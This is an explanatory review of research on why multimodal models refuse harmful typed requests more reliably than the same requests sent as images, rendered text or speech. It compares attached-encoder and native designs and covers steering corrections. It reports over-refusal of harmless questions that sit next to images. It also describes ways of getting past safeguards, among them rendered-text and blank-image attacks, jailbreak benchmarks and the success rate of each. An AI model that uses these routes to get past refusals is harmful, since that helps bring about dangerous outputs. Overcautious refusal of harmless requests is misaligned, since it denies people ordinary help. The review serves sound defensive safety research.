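# Do attached encoders cause the safety gaps between text, image and audio inputs, or do natively multimodal models have them too?

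## How models take in images and sound, and what a safety gap between inputs is

Large language models learn to predict the next word by training on very large collections of text. Most leading models now also accept images, and many accept recorded speech. Researchers call these models multimodal. After the main round of training, known as pretraining, developers add safety tuning, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This tuning often works unevenly, so a model may decline a typed request but comply when the same request comes as a picture or a recording. Researchers do not agree on what causes this gap. The first suspected cause is that developers build most of these models by attaching a separate component, which processes images or sound, to a finished text model. If that is the cause, models trained on text, images and sound together from the start should decline harmful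 requests more consistently across inputs.

A user can ask a model for instructions on building a pipe bomb in several ways. They can type the request. They can also put it in an image as text, which is called rendered text, and type only a line asking the model to follow the text in the picture. They can upload a photograph of a finished bomb and type a question about how to make the object shown, so that the harmful part of the request isn't in words. Or they can say the request aloud and send the recording.

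These four differ more than they seem to. Typed and rendered text contain the same words. A photograph leaves the intent partly open, since someone could ask about the object for many reasons. Speech has the words, but also an accent, a tone of voice and background noise, any of which can garble the request before the model answers or refuses it.

### What the gap measures

A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines. The cross-modal safety gap compares that rate across forms of the same requests:

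gap = refusal rate on text − refusal rate on the matched other input

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and declines 90 of them when they are typed but only 65 when the same text is rendered as images. The gap is 90 − 65 = 25 percentage points. If the model declined 95 of the rendered requests, the gap would be −5 percentage points, meaning the model is stricter with images than with typed text.

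A model can have a gap of zero without being safe or useful. A model that declines nothing has a gap of 0 − 0 = 0, and one that declines everything, including harmless requests, has a gap of 100 − 100 = 0. Interpreting the gap therefore also requires the refusal rate and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

Real models come close to these awkward cases. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, counted harmful answers from two open models. LLaVA-OV, which has an attached image encoder, gave them to 44.8% of harmful texts and 70.6% of harmful images. For Chameleon, a model from Meta without an attached encoder, the figures were 51.6% and 52.0%. Chameleon is almost perfectly even, and it fails about half the time either way. (The texts and images were separate samples of 500, not the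 same requests in two forms, so neither difference is a gap in the strict sense.)

Over-refusal matters just as much when interpreting a negative gap. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 472 harmful intents, each presented in many combinations of picture and typed query. In the combinations closest to the definition above, the typed query was a neutral template asking for the steps of the activity in the picture, so all the harm came through the image. Google's Gemma 4 31B declined 94.5% of the typed requests and 99.5% of the rendered ones, a gap of −5.0 points. But when the researchers put an unrelated harmless question next to the rendered request, the model declined 32.1% of the time, against 1.8% for harmless questions with no picture. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B had a gap of −0.4 points and declined 10.6% of the harmless questions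 next to rendered requests. It is debatable whether these refusals are mistakes, since the picture does contain a harmful request, but the gap alone doesn't show how differently the two models respond to the harmless questions.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on which input is compared with typed text. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of typed requests, 78.8% of requests rendered as images of text, and 62.1% of those conveyed by a harmful image without words. For the same model and list of intents, the gap is therefore 11.9 points with rendered text and 28.6 points with wordless images. Some of the larger gap may have nothing to do with safety tuning, because the model has less to refuse if the image does not make the intent clear.

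*MMAligner* (2026) tries to rule this out. In its experiments, when unsafe requests moved from text to multimodal form, refusals fell by 31.61% on average across four open models, by 26.02% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and by 22.12% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. The researchers then had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judge whether the two versions of each request had the same intent, and they judged that it was the same in 97% and 98% of cases. This is decent evidence that a model can recover the intent from the multimodal version when asked to look for it, but weaker evidence that it does so while answering the request.

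Another set-up, often reported under the same heading, tests how adding a picture to a typed harmful request affects refusals. Li and colleagues found that a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. For the small Qwen3-VL-2B, even a blank image raised the rate from 85.6% to 95.6%. These results show that a picture can change how often a model refuses a typed request, but they are not cross-modal gaps as defined here, because the harmful request is typed in both conditions.

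Many papers report an unsafe rate instead of a refusal rate, frequently under the name attack success rate. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, define it as

unsafe rate = (1/N) × Σ J(yᵢ)

where N is the number of harmful prompts, yᵢ is the model's answer to prompt i, and J equals 1 if a judge (in their case another language model) deems the answer harmful and 0 if not.

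A model can respond without refusing or doing harm, for instance by describing the picture and ignoring the request, so its unsafe rate can be lower than 100% minus its refusal rate. The hypothetical model declines 90 of the 100 typed requests, answers 6 harmfully and answers 4 harmlessly. It declines 65 of the 100 rendered requests, answers 15 harmfully and gives confused, harmless answers to the other 20. The refusal rates differ by 25 points, but the unsafe rates differ by only 9. Confused answers are probably more common with pictures and speech than with typed text, at least in weaker models, so a gap in refusal rates can overstate the difference in danger.

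*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate images as well as interpret them, separates these outcomes. It also distinguishes refusals the model writes itself from those where the system around it blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. This distinction matters for commercial products because an outside filter can even out refusal rates regardless of what the model would have done.

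Safety gaps can also exist between speech and text, and either input can be the less safe one. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared how toxic models' responses were when the same prompts were typed and spoken. Microsoft's Phi4 tended to give more toxic responses to speech and Alibaba's Qwen2 to text, though neither difference was very large.

### Attaching an encoder to a finished text model

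A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. These lists then pass through the network's layers, each of which transforms them. To add pictures to a finished text model, a developer needs a way to turn a picture into lists of numbers that the model can process alongside those for words.

The usual solution has three parts. An encoder, already trained on many images, converts the picture into numerical features. A small connector converts those features into the format of the language model's embeddings. The language model, here called the text backbone, processes these features in the same sequence as the user's words and writes the answer. A model built this way is called an adapter-based model. It also uses late fusion, in which images or sound pass through their own encoder before they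 reach the language model.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set the pattern with LLaVA. Their encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and their backbone was Vicuna, an open chat model. The connector was a single matrix W. If Z stands for the features that CLIP produces from a picture, the backbone receives

H = W · Z

where each item in H has the same length as a word embedding. Training went in two stages. First came captions: the researchers showed the model 595,000 pictures and adjusted W, and only W, to make the correct caption as probable as possible. The encoder and the backbone stayed frozen, so the backbone learned nothing new at this point. The matrix learned to express pictures in terms the backbone could already use.

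The model was then instruction-tuned on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures, which a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates. They comprised 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. This stage updated the matrix and the backbone but not the encoder. None of the three categories covered refusals. Training only on helpful answers about pictures could have weakened any tendency to refuse that Vicuna already had, and nothing in this stage extended that tendency to images.

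Training a model this way takes little compute. In a later version, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a small neural network and trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million public examples in about a day, using one machine with eight graphics processors. This presumably explains much of the design's popularity, and why so much of the safety research is on LLaVA or a related model.

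Newer adapter-based models keep the three parts but train them far more. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) describes how it built Qwen3-VL. The encoder is SigLIP-2, a later model in the style of CLIP. A two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token for the backbone, which comes from the text model Qwen3. Additional connectors take features from three depths of the encoder and add them inside the first three layers of the backbone. The team first trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens. It then trained the encoder, connector and backbone together on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data, followed by about 1.1 trillion more with longer inputs. The term "bolted-on" accurately describes such a model's origin but leaves out this extensive joint training.

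*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling (2026)* uses "late fusion" only for models like LLaVA, where training never adjusts the encoder, and calls models whose encoder is also trained "mid-fusion". The broader sense of late fusion, which covers both, is more useful for safety because the question is whether having a separate encoder makes any difference.

Models take in sound the same way. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) lists the parts of several such models. Qwen2.5-Omni uses a modified version of the audio encoder from Whisper, a speech-recognition system. Phi-4 Multimodal combines the text model Phi-4-Mini with a 460-million-parameter audio encoder and a separate image encoder.

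### Feeding everything into one network

Early fusion removes the large separate encoder. All types of input enter one network as a single sequence of tokens, and that network must itself learn to interpret images and sound.

Chameleon does this by converting pictures into tokens, the same form it uses for text. According to *MoMa* (2024), an image tokenizer turns a picture of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of 8,192 visual codes. These codes and the text tokens belong to a single vocabulary of 65,536 entries, and the network treats a picture as 1,024 more tokens in the sequence. Chameleon was trained from scratch on around 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024). Because it learns to predict the next token, whether text or image, it can generate pictures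 as well as interpret them, which makes it a unified model. The tokenizer is itself a learned component, so under a strict definition it could count as a small encoder.

Other early-fusion models do not use visual codes. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut each picture into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and applied a single linear operation, multiplication by a matrix, to give each square the same dimensions as a text token. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 256 tokens. Their standard training mixture was 45% pictures with captions, 45% documents in which text and pictures alternate, and 10% plain text. Training for models of this type usually scores only text predictions, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, so the model learns to use pictures as context but not to generate them.

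A current example is the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a family of open models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it takes image squares of 48 × 48 pixels, with three color values per pixel. It converts each square with a single large matrix multiplication, then adds numbers that mark the square's position in the image. It cuts raw audio into 40-millisecond pieces, each of which is a list of 640 numbers at 16,000 measurements per second, and uses another matrix multiplication to turn each list into a token.

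Encoder-free models learn to do something like a speech encoder's job in their first layers. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) tracked how two such models, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, process speech from layer to layer. The early layers first capture raw acoustic detail. The match with the sounds of language peaks at layer 8 in Gemma and layer 7 in Inkling, and the match with particular words peaks at layer 9 in both. Sentence meaning comes later. The lack of a separate encoder therefore doesn't rule out a safety gap between speech and text. The experiments did not test refusals, so it remains unknown whether the output of these layers triggers refusal more reliably than the output of a separate encoder.

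### What "native" can mean

Developers train a natively multimodal model on several input types together from the start of pretraining. Such models can differ from "bolted-on" ones in at least three ways: when non-text data enters training, whether the model has a separate encoder, and which input types the safety tuning covered. People often treat these as a single difference, but a developer can decide each one separately.

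Models trained on several kinds of input from the start quite often still use an encoder. The network in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) was trained from scratch on a mixture of text and visual data, but it received images through a frozen encoder. Shukor and colleagues trained native models both with and without an encoder. Google DeepMind describes the whole Gemma 4 family as natively multimodal, but every size except the 12B has a frozen encoder.

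| Model | When images or sound enter training | Separate encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | After text pretraining | Yes, frozen | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | After text pretraining | Yes, trained further with the backbone | Qwen |
| Gemma 4 31B | During pretraining | Yes, frozen | Google DeepMind |
| Kimi K3 | Jointly with the multimodal backbone | Yes, trained from scratch | Brown and colleagues |
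| Gemma 4 12B | From scratch | No, only a light projection | Google DeepMind |
| Chameleon | From scratch | No, only an image tokenizer | *MoMa* |

Developers' own labels don't help much in sorting models. In its announcement post, *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud calls the model a "native vision-language model", and Qwen's model card mentions "early fusion training on multimodal tokens". But Shukor and colleagues use "early fusion" for models with almost no image-specific parts. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes how Qwen3.5 still passes images through a vision encoder and a merging step before they reach the language model. Shukor and colleagues also reserve "native" for models without a separately pretrained encoder, which would exclude most of the Gemma 4 family.

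*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of an encoder into three design decisions: prior visual training, a set of parameters that only images use, and the placement of those parameters before the point where images and text meet. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was built without the prior training but has the other two. Brown and colleagues add that comparing published models cannot isolate the effect of any one decision, because the models also differ in data, architecture and computing power. They studied how well models answer questions about pictures, but the problem applies at least as strongly to refusals, because models also differ in safety tuning.

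Those differences are the hardest to find out about. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 on text and image inputs with its safety filters off, and reports minimal policy violations for both and few unjustified refusals. It does not state which input types the safety tuning used, and it gives no such result for speech, which three of the five sizes accept. Yet that choice of input types could determine how large the gap is. One developer could pretrain a model on all input types together, then train it to refuse harmful requests only when they are typed. Another could attach an encoder to a text model, then train it on thousands of harmful pictures paired with the right refusals. If the second model had the smaller gap, that would reveal very little about encoders.

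The gap has three competing explanations. The attachment explanation is that an encoder and connector pass images and sound to the text backbone in a form unlike the text on which it learned to refuse, so it often fails to refuse. The explanation from text-centred safety tuning is that models refuse typed requests more reliably because developers taught refusal mostly with typed requests. If so, a native model tuned the same way would have the same gap. The integration explanation is that training one network to handle several input types together weakens its refusals or makes them harder to instil, in which case native models could be less safe than attached ones.

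## The view that attaching an encoder causes the gap

According to the attachment explanation, an adapter-based model's text backbone learned to refuse from typed examples, so its refusals depend on the activations (the lists of numbers each layer of the network computes) that typed requests produce. The connector's training requires only that the backbone can use its output to produce a correct caption or transcript. It doesn't require a photograph of a bomb to produce the same activations as the word "bomb". Images and sound therefore produce activations that safety tuning never covered, and the model doesn't refuse.

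A model like LLaVA, trained only on helpful answers about pictures, can learn to understand pictures without learning that it should also refuse harmful questions about them. It can therefore understand a picture well enough to answer a harmful question about it and still fail to refuse.

A little algebra makes the claim more exact. In text models, the requests that a model refuses tend to differ from those it answers along one direction in the activations, called the refusal direction. Call this direction r, the activations of a typed request h, and the shift that a picture causes d. In a simplified model, the request is refused when its score along r exceeds a threshold t:

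r · (h + d) = r · h + r · d > t

Suppose the typed request scores 3 and the threshold is 2, so the model refuses. A picture that contributes −1.5 along r lowers the score to 1.5, and the model answers. A picture that moves the activations a long way at right angles to r doesn't change the score. One with a positive contribution makes the model stricter. This is only a sketch, because real networks build up a refusal over many layers. But it shows that a safety gap depends on whether pictures land on the permissive side of the boundary, which is easy to confuse with whether they land far from text.

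### Moving image inputs back toward text

Two early studies, both from October 2024, did much to establish the attachment explanation, though they tested models that are now small and old. The first, *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a close relative, ShareGPT4V, all of which have a CLIP encoder and a Vicuna backbone. Its main benchmark, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful typed requests, each with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need to answer the request. The researchers gave the models each request in five forms: with its picture, with a blank picture, with a picture degraded by noise, with a caption in place of the picture, and alone.

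The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the requests alone, 5.52% with captions, 61.53% with pictures and 56.87% with blank pictures. Nearly all of the rise therefore came from the presence of a picture, whatever it showed. The 13-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 0.68% to 31.80% with pictures and 38.51% with blank ones. The smaller LLaVA's rate rose less on a second benchmark of 330 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals), from 12.73% to 21.52%.

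The harmful words are always typed, so these differences aren't cross-modal gaps in the strict sense. But the test is in one respect better controlled than a true gap measurement, because the model's weights and the harmful words are the same in every condition, so only the picture could have weakened the refusals.

Liu and colleagues then plotted the activations of the last input token, using a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Inputs with a picture, even a blank one, formed a cluster well away from inputs without one. On its own this shows distance and says nothing about refusals, so the researchers tried to undo the shift while the model was running. Their correction is

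h* = h₀ + α(hₜ − h_c)

where h₀ is the activation for the request with its picture, h_c the activation with a meaningless picture, hₜ the activation for the text alone, and α the strength of the correction. The difference in brackets estimates what the mere presence of a picture does to the activations, and the formula takes it away. Calculated separately for each request, the correction lowered the smaller LLaVA's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%. A single correction for the whole dataset lowered it to 5.41%. Accuracy on a set of science questions slipped from 68.03% to about 66% in both cases. Too strong a correction, with α at 2, made the model malfunction.

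This is weaker support than it looks, because the formula makes some of the recovery automatic. When the user's picture is blank, h₀ and h_c are the same, and with α at 1 the formula returns hₜ, the activation for the text alone. The result is more informative with a real picture, but hₜ still comes from a typed request that contains all the harm. If the harm were only in the picture, hₜ would come from a harmless sentence and there would be no refusal to recover. The experiment doesn't test that case, because both benchmarks put the harm in words.

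*VLM-GUARD* (2025) partly addresses this view. On 100 harmful typed requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 15%, or to 34% with a blank picture attached. The researchers found the directions in the text backbone that best separate harmful from harmless questions, and used them to alter the activations of requests that looked harmful. The rate fell to 4% for text alone and 6% with the blank picture. On another 100 requests, which only make sense with both the picture and the text, it fell from 72% to 6%. But if the method had only restored the safety lost by attaching a picture, the text-only rate would have stayed at 15%. The method seems to make the model more likely to refuse in general, which would lower all these rates whatever had caused the gap.

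*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about the direction of the shift. The researchers paired each request that had a picture with a version that had a caption instead, keeping the content roughly the same. For each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations. When they trained it on text and tested it on pictures, it labelled about 95% of the harmless requests safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. The pictures had moved most harmful requests to the safe side of the boundary learned from text. The researchers also found that the model gave harmful answers more often when the shift lined up more closely with the direction from harmful to harmless text. In the notation above, r · d was negative, and more negative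 when refusals failed.

Another of their results fits the explanation less well. If pictures merely moved the activations somewhere new, a classifier trained on picture inputs should find the boundary in the new place and do about as well as one trained on text. It reached about 65% in the middle layers, against about 90% for text. Some of the information about harm therefore seems to be missing or tangled up once a picture is involved, and moving the activations back can't restore information that isn't there. (The captions may account for part of the difference. A model wrote them with the request in view, and could have put into words a danger that the picture only hinted at.)

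### Changed weights and unfamiliar inputs

In the second early study, *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined how building an adapter-based model affects the backbone itself. They started from LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a Meta text model with extensive safety tuning, and followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, whose second stage also trains the backbone. To rule out harmful training data as the cause, they removed every example whose text a safety classifier flagged or whose picture an image detector flagged.

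The model became much less safe anyway. Its average unsafe rate on typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On three multimodal benchmarks the average was 96.2%, with no earlier figure for comparison because the original model can't accept images. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Vicuna as the backbone, the rate on typed requests rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, and the multimodal rate was 97.3%.

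Typed requests never pass through the encoder or the connector, so the rise from 10.4% to 54.4% must come from changes to the backbone's weights during training on pictures. Liu and colleagues isolated a different mechanism, in which the weights stayed fixed and only the input changed. An adapter-based model can suffer from both. Training on pictures weakens its refusals, and the pictures then reach it in a form that triggers those refusals less reliably.

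One experiment in Lee and colleagues partly separates the two. The researchers froze layers 6 to 14 of the backbone, which earlier work had identified as especially important for refusing, and trained the rest on pictures. Compared with full training, the unsafe rate on typed requests fell from 58.6% to 41.3%, while the multimodal rate fell only from 97.3% to 91.5%. (The starting figures are a little higher than the headline ones.) Freezing the layers below or above these did not help with either. So protecting the weights recovers some refusals to typed requests but few to pictures, as one would expect if pictures fail to trigger refusals even where the weights are intact. But the multimodal rate is so close to 100% that a partial improvement may barely show.

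The reported average unsafe rate on text, 54.4%, evidently gives most of the weight to WildJailbreak, a benchmark that draws on tricks people have used to get around refusals. The unsafe rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak and from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, and a plain mean of the two final figures would be 42.2%. The original model also refused 68% of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. After training on pictures it refused 19.6%, so some of the lost refusals were unnecessary. The model's average score over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after the training.

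The multimodal figure of 96.2% also depends heavily on the counting method. In the same study, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a multimodal unsafe rate of 97.3%, averaged over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and a third benchmark. Yang and colleagues, using a different judge model and a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned with less compute, measured between 30.4% and 36.4% on the parts of MM-SafetyBench and 59.0% on FigStep. The two versions are so similar that they are unlikely to differ this much, so most of the difference probably comes from the judges and how the researchers ran the benchmarks. Comparing results within a study is therefore much more reliable than comparing them across studies.

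Researchers also disagree about how much training on images weakens the backbone's safety. Zou and colleagues cite two studies that found backbones lost very little safety after this training. The 1.91% that Liu and colleagues measured for LLaVA on typed requests also suggests a small loss, since its backbone had the same kind of training. The choice of requests may explain part of the disagreement, because a backbone could keep refusing blunt requests, like those in VLSafe, while becoming less resistant to disguised ones.

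The two mechanisms have opposite effects on the measured gap. Unfamiliar inputs widen it by lowering the refusal rate on pictures. Damaged weights also lower the refusal rate on typed requests, which by itself narrows the gap but makes the model more dangerous. Comparing the finished model with the untouched text backbone captures both kinds of damage, while comparing its answers to pictures with its answers to typed requests captures only the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

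### Measuring the distance and reducing it

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, models whose pictures lie closer to text should be safer, and moving the pictures closer during training should help. Yang and colleagues tested both predictions. The distance they studied is known as the modality gap, which is a separation between a model's internal representations of pictures and of text. (It is a property of the representations, unlike the cross-modal safety gap, which is a difference in behavior.) They measured it with the Modality Integration Rate, or MIR, which other researchers had introduced in 2024:

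MIR = log Σₖ FID( ω(αₖ fₖᵛ), ω(αₖ fₖᵗ) )

Here fₖᵛ and fₖᵗ are the representations of the image tokens and text tokens at layer k, and the sum runs over all layers. The factor αₖ rescales both so that text tokens have an average length of 1, and ω removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two clouds of points by their centers and their spread:

FID = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr( Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½ )

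where the μ are the averages of the two clouds and the Σ are matrices that describe how each cloud spreads out. If pictures and text occupied the same region in the same way, both terms would be zero. A higher MIR means a wider separation.

The researchers compared MIR with the unsafe rate on 750 harmful typed prompts from the HADES benchmark, each with a matching picture from a web search. The unsafe rate had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR after fine-tuning and 0.78 with MIR after pretraining, which here means the stage that trains only the connector. The two MIR values had a correlation of 0.93, so a model that began with a wide modality gap tended to keep it.

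These correlations rest on very few models. The paper refers to five models but names four. The appendix lists five checkpoints, but four are versions of LLaVA-1.5, and because some share a connector, there are only three distinct values of MIR after pretraining. With five independent models, a correlation of 0.71 has a p-value of about 0.18, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 18% of the time. A correlation of 0.78 has a p-value of about 0.12. Even these p-values are too low, because the checkpoints are so closely related.

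The second test carries more weight because the researchers changed the distance themselves. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, so that the connector paid a penalty for placing image tokens far from text tokens:

L = L_caption + α · (1/mn) Σₐ Σᵦ ‖fₐᵛ − fᵦᵗ‖²

L_caption is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong caption. The double sum is the average squared distance between the m image tokens and the n text tokens of the same example, measured at the input to the backbone. α keeps the two parts at a similar size. Before this change, image and text embeddings were more than 30 times as far apart as text embeddings were from each other. The method, which the researchers call ReGap, adds no safety data and leaves later fine-tuning unchanged.

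The largest improvement was on the HADES prompts with web pictures, where the extra term lowered the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 68.3% to 52.0%. This drop of 16.3 percentage points is more than six times the standard error expected from 750 prompts, although that calculation leaves out variation between training runs. The last column below gives the share of the difference from the original Vicuna, tested on text alone, that remained with the extra term.

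| Benchmark | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap | Difference remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, web pictures | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% | 61% |
| HADES, adversarial pictures | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% | 66% |
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% | 88% |
| MM-SafetyBench, rendered text | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% | 84% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% | 94% |
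| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 100% |
| FigStep, rendered text | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 100% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% | 85% |

About 85% of the average difference remained. The method helped most on HADES, where the user types the harmful request alongside a picture. It helped least on FigStep and most of MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture and the typed text is harmless, which are the cases that the cross-modal gap is about. Results for the other two models were better. ReGap lowered ShareGPT4V's average from 39.5% to 30.6%, and its FigStep result fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. MiniGPT-4 went from 54.4% to 30.1%, but that figure covers only HADES because the model couldn't follow the instructions in the other benchmarks.

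The modality gap could matter more than the 15% suggests. The untouched Vicuna is a demanding standard, because fine-tuning LLaVA on pictures also changed the backbone's weights. If that training did the kind of damage that Lee and colleagues describe, part of the remaining 85% has nothing to do with where image embeddings fall, and a method that works only on the connector couldn't have removed it.

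The MIR values are evidence against this view. ReGap lowered LLaVA's MIR after fine-tuning from 3.81 to 1.85, which is about a sevenfold drop in the underlying distance if MIR uses the natural logarithm, yet most of the unsafe answers remained. ShareGPT4V has a higher MIR (2.53) than LLaVA with ReGap, but it gave unsafe answers to fewer of the HADES prompts with web pictures (47.2% compared with 52.0%). So distance from text does contribute to unsafe answers in these models, but it is a poor predictor of their number. We would expect this from the score formula, because MIR measures the whole shift and only the part along the refusal direction affects refusals.

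### Speech through an attached encoder

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about sound in *SARSteer*, a study of audio-language models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. Its audio encoder passes speech through 32 layers before the backbone receives it, whereas typed words enter the backbone directly. They suspect that this heavy processing is why speech ends up so far from text.

They converted harmful questions from text and image benchmarks into synthetic speech and added a typed instruction to give detailed steps for the question in the audio. On questions from FigStep, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 51.6% of the spoken questions, while the text model Qwen2, which the researchers describe as its backbone, did so for 10.0% of the typed ones. The figures were 27.5% and 17.7% on SORRY-Bench, and 2.9% and 0.4% on AdvBench, an old and widely used set of harmful requests.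 Like the comparison with Vicuna, this one is between two models, so the differences could include damage to the weights as well as the effect of speech. They may also be slightly too high, because when people checked 500 answers from several of the audio models, they found that the automatic judge had marked 43 safe answers as harmful and missed only 3 harmful ones.

Zou and colleagues found that pictures made the activations for harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, but in Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless speech were far apart at every layer examined. On a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, harmful and harmless speech scored 0.06, compared with 0.67 for harmful and harmless text. The model may well have the information it needs to refuse. If so, speech is a better example than pictures of the attachment explanation in its pure form, where the model detects the harm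 but this doesn't trigger a refusal. In text, however, the two kinds of request separate only in the middle layers, once the network has worked out some of their meaning. Speech could be separated from the first layers because the encoder has already extracted meaning, or because of some accidental difference between the recordings.

Attempts to correct the model also had different results for speech and text. A common way to make a text model refuse more is to compute a vector from its activations, such as the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, and add it while the model runs. The vectors that Lin and colleagues computed from speech instead raised the harmful rate on the spoken FigStep questions from 51.6% to 84.0% with one version and 90.8% with another.

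They then took the vector from text. They added the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." to the spoken harmful questions and measured how the average activations changed:

v = mean activation with the sentence − mean activation without it

To keep the model from refusing everything, they removed from v the ten directions along which harmless requests vary most, then added the remainder, scaled by 0.1, to the activations. The harmful rate fell from 51.6% to 10.8%, close to the text model's 10.0%. The model also got better at telling harmful questions from similar harmless ones. The average of its refusal rate on the harmful questions and its acceptance rate on the harmless ones rose from 70.2% to about 80%.

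Unlike the correction in *VLM-GUARD*, this one doesn't look like a general push toward refusing. It had a large effect where speech had weakened the refusals, but when the researchers applied the same method to the plain text model, that model's harmful rate on typed FigStep questions hardly changed, from 10.0% to 10.4%. This is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that an adapter-based model can keep a working ability to refuse which its new kind of input fails to trigger.

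That result comes from one model, though, and the method did less for most of the newer ones. On the spoken FigStep questions, it lowered the harmful rate from 42.0% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 34.0% to 30.0% for Mistral's Voxtral-Mini-3B. Qwen3-Omni-30B also receives speech through a separate encoder, but its rate was only 7.2% before the method was applied, so having an encoder doesn't necessarily make a model answer harmful speech. Without results on typed questions, it is impossible to say how large these models' gaps are.

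### What the studies of attached models leave open

In the score formula, a picture can push the activations either way, and recent results suggest that it does. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to typed requests with and without a blank image attached. The image raised the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 48% to 81% on Mistral's Pixtral-12B and by 39 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rate barely changed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter. It already gave harmful answers to only 2% of the harmful requests, so the effect appeared on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. It declined a little over half of these without an image, and 28 to 32 percentage points more with one.

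These models all have a separate image encoder, but the same blank image made some of them more permissive and one of them stricter. The simplest version of the attachment explanation, that leaving the region of text switches refusals off, can't account for the stricter model. A weaker version is that unfamiliar inputs make refusals unreliable, and the rest of a model's training determines whether it becomes stricter or more permissive. This version fits both results, and it fits the Qwen family. Across three Qwen generations, from oldest to newest, a blank image changed the refusal rate on harmless sensitive requests by 8, 1 and 28 points, and only the last change is clearly more than noise. Qwen kept an attached encoder throughout, so some other change in how it built or trained the models must be responsible, possibly the safety tuning.

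The main objection to all of this evidence is that these researchers examined the activations or weights of adapter-based models only. They varied the picture while holding the model fixed, or changed the backbone's training, or changed what the connector learned. None of them trained a comparable model on text and images together from the start and ran the same tests on it. Their results can therefore show how refusals fail in adapter-based models, but not that other designs avoid the failure.

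Little in the proposed mechanism strictly requires an encoder. Any training after safety tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A network without an encoder could also represent pictures and text in separate regions, and some native models do refuse unevenly in a similar way. The studies also do not settle whether the encoder matters more than the lack of safety examples with pictures, since adding such examples sharply lowers the unsafe rate even when the encoder stays in place. ReGap comes closest to testing the design, because it changes only how the connector places pictures relative to text. It shows that this placement has some effect within an adapter-based model, but it does not show how a native model would place pictures relative to its own refusal direction.

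## The view that text-centred safety training causes the gap

The rival explanation puts the cause in the safety tuning, whatever the design of the network. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the examples from which models learn to refuse are typed requests.
2. A model learns to refuse from the cues in those examples, such as the word "bomb" in a request for instructions.
3. A photograph of a bomb, or a voice asking about one, doesn't supply those cues in the form the model learned.
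4. Any model tuned this way will therefore refuse typed requests more reliably than pictures or speech, however it takes them in.

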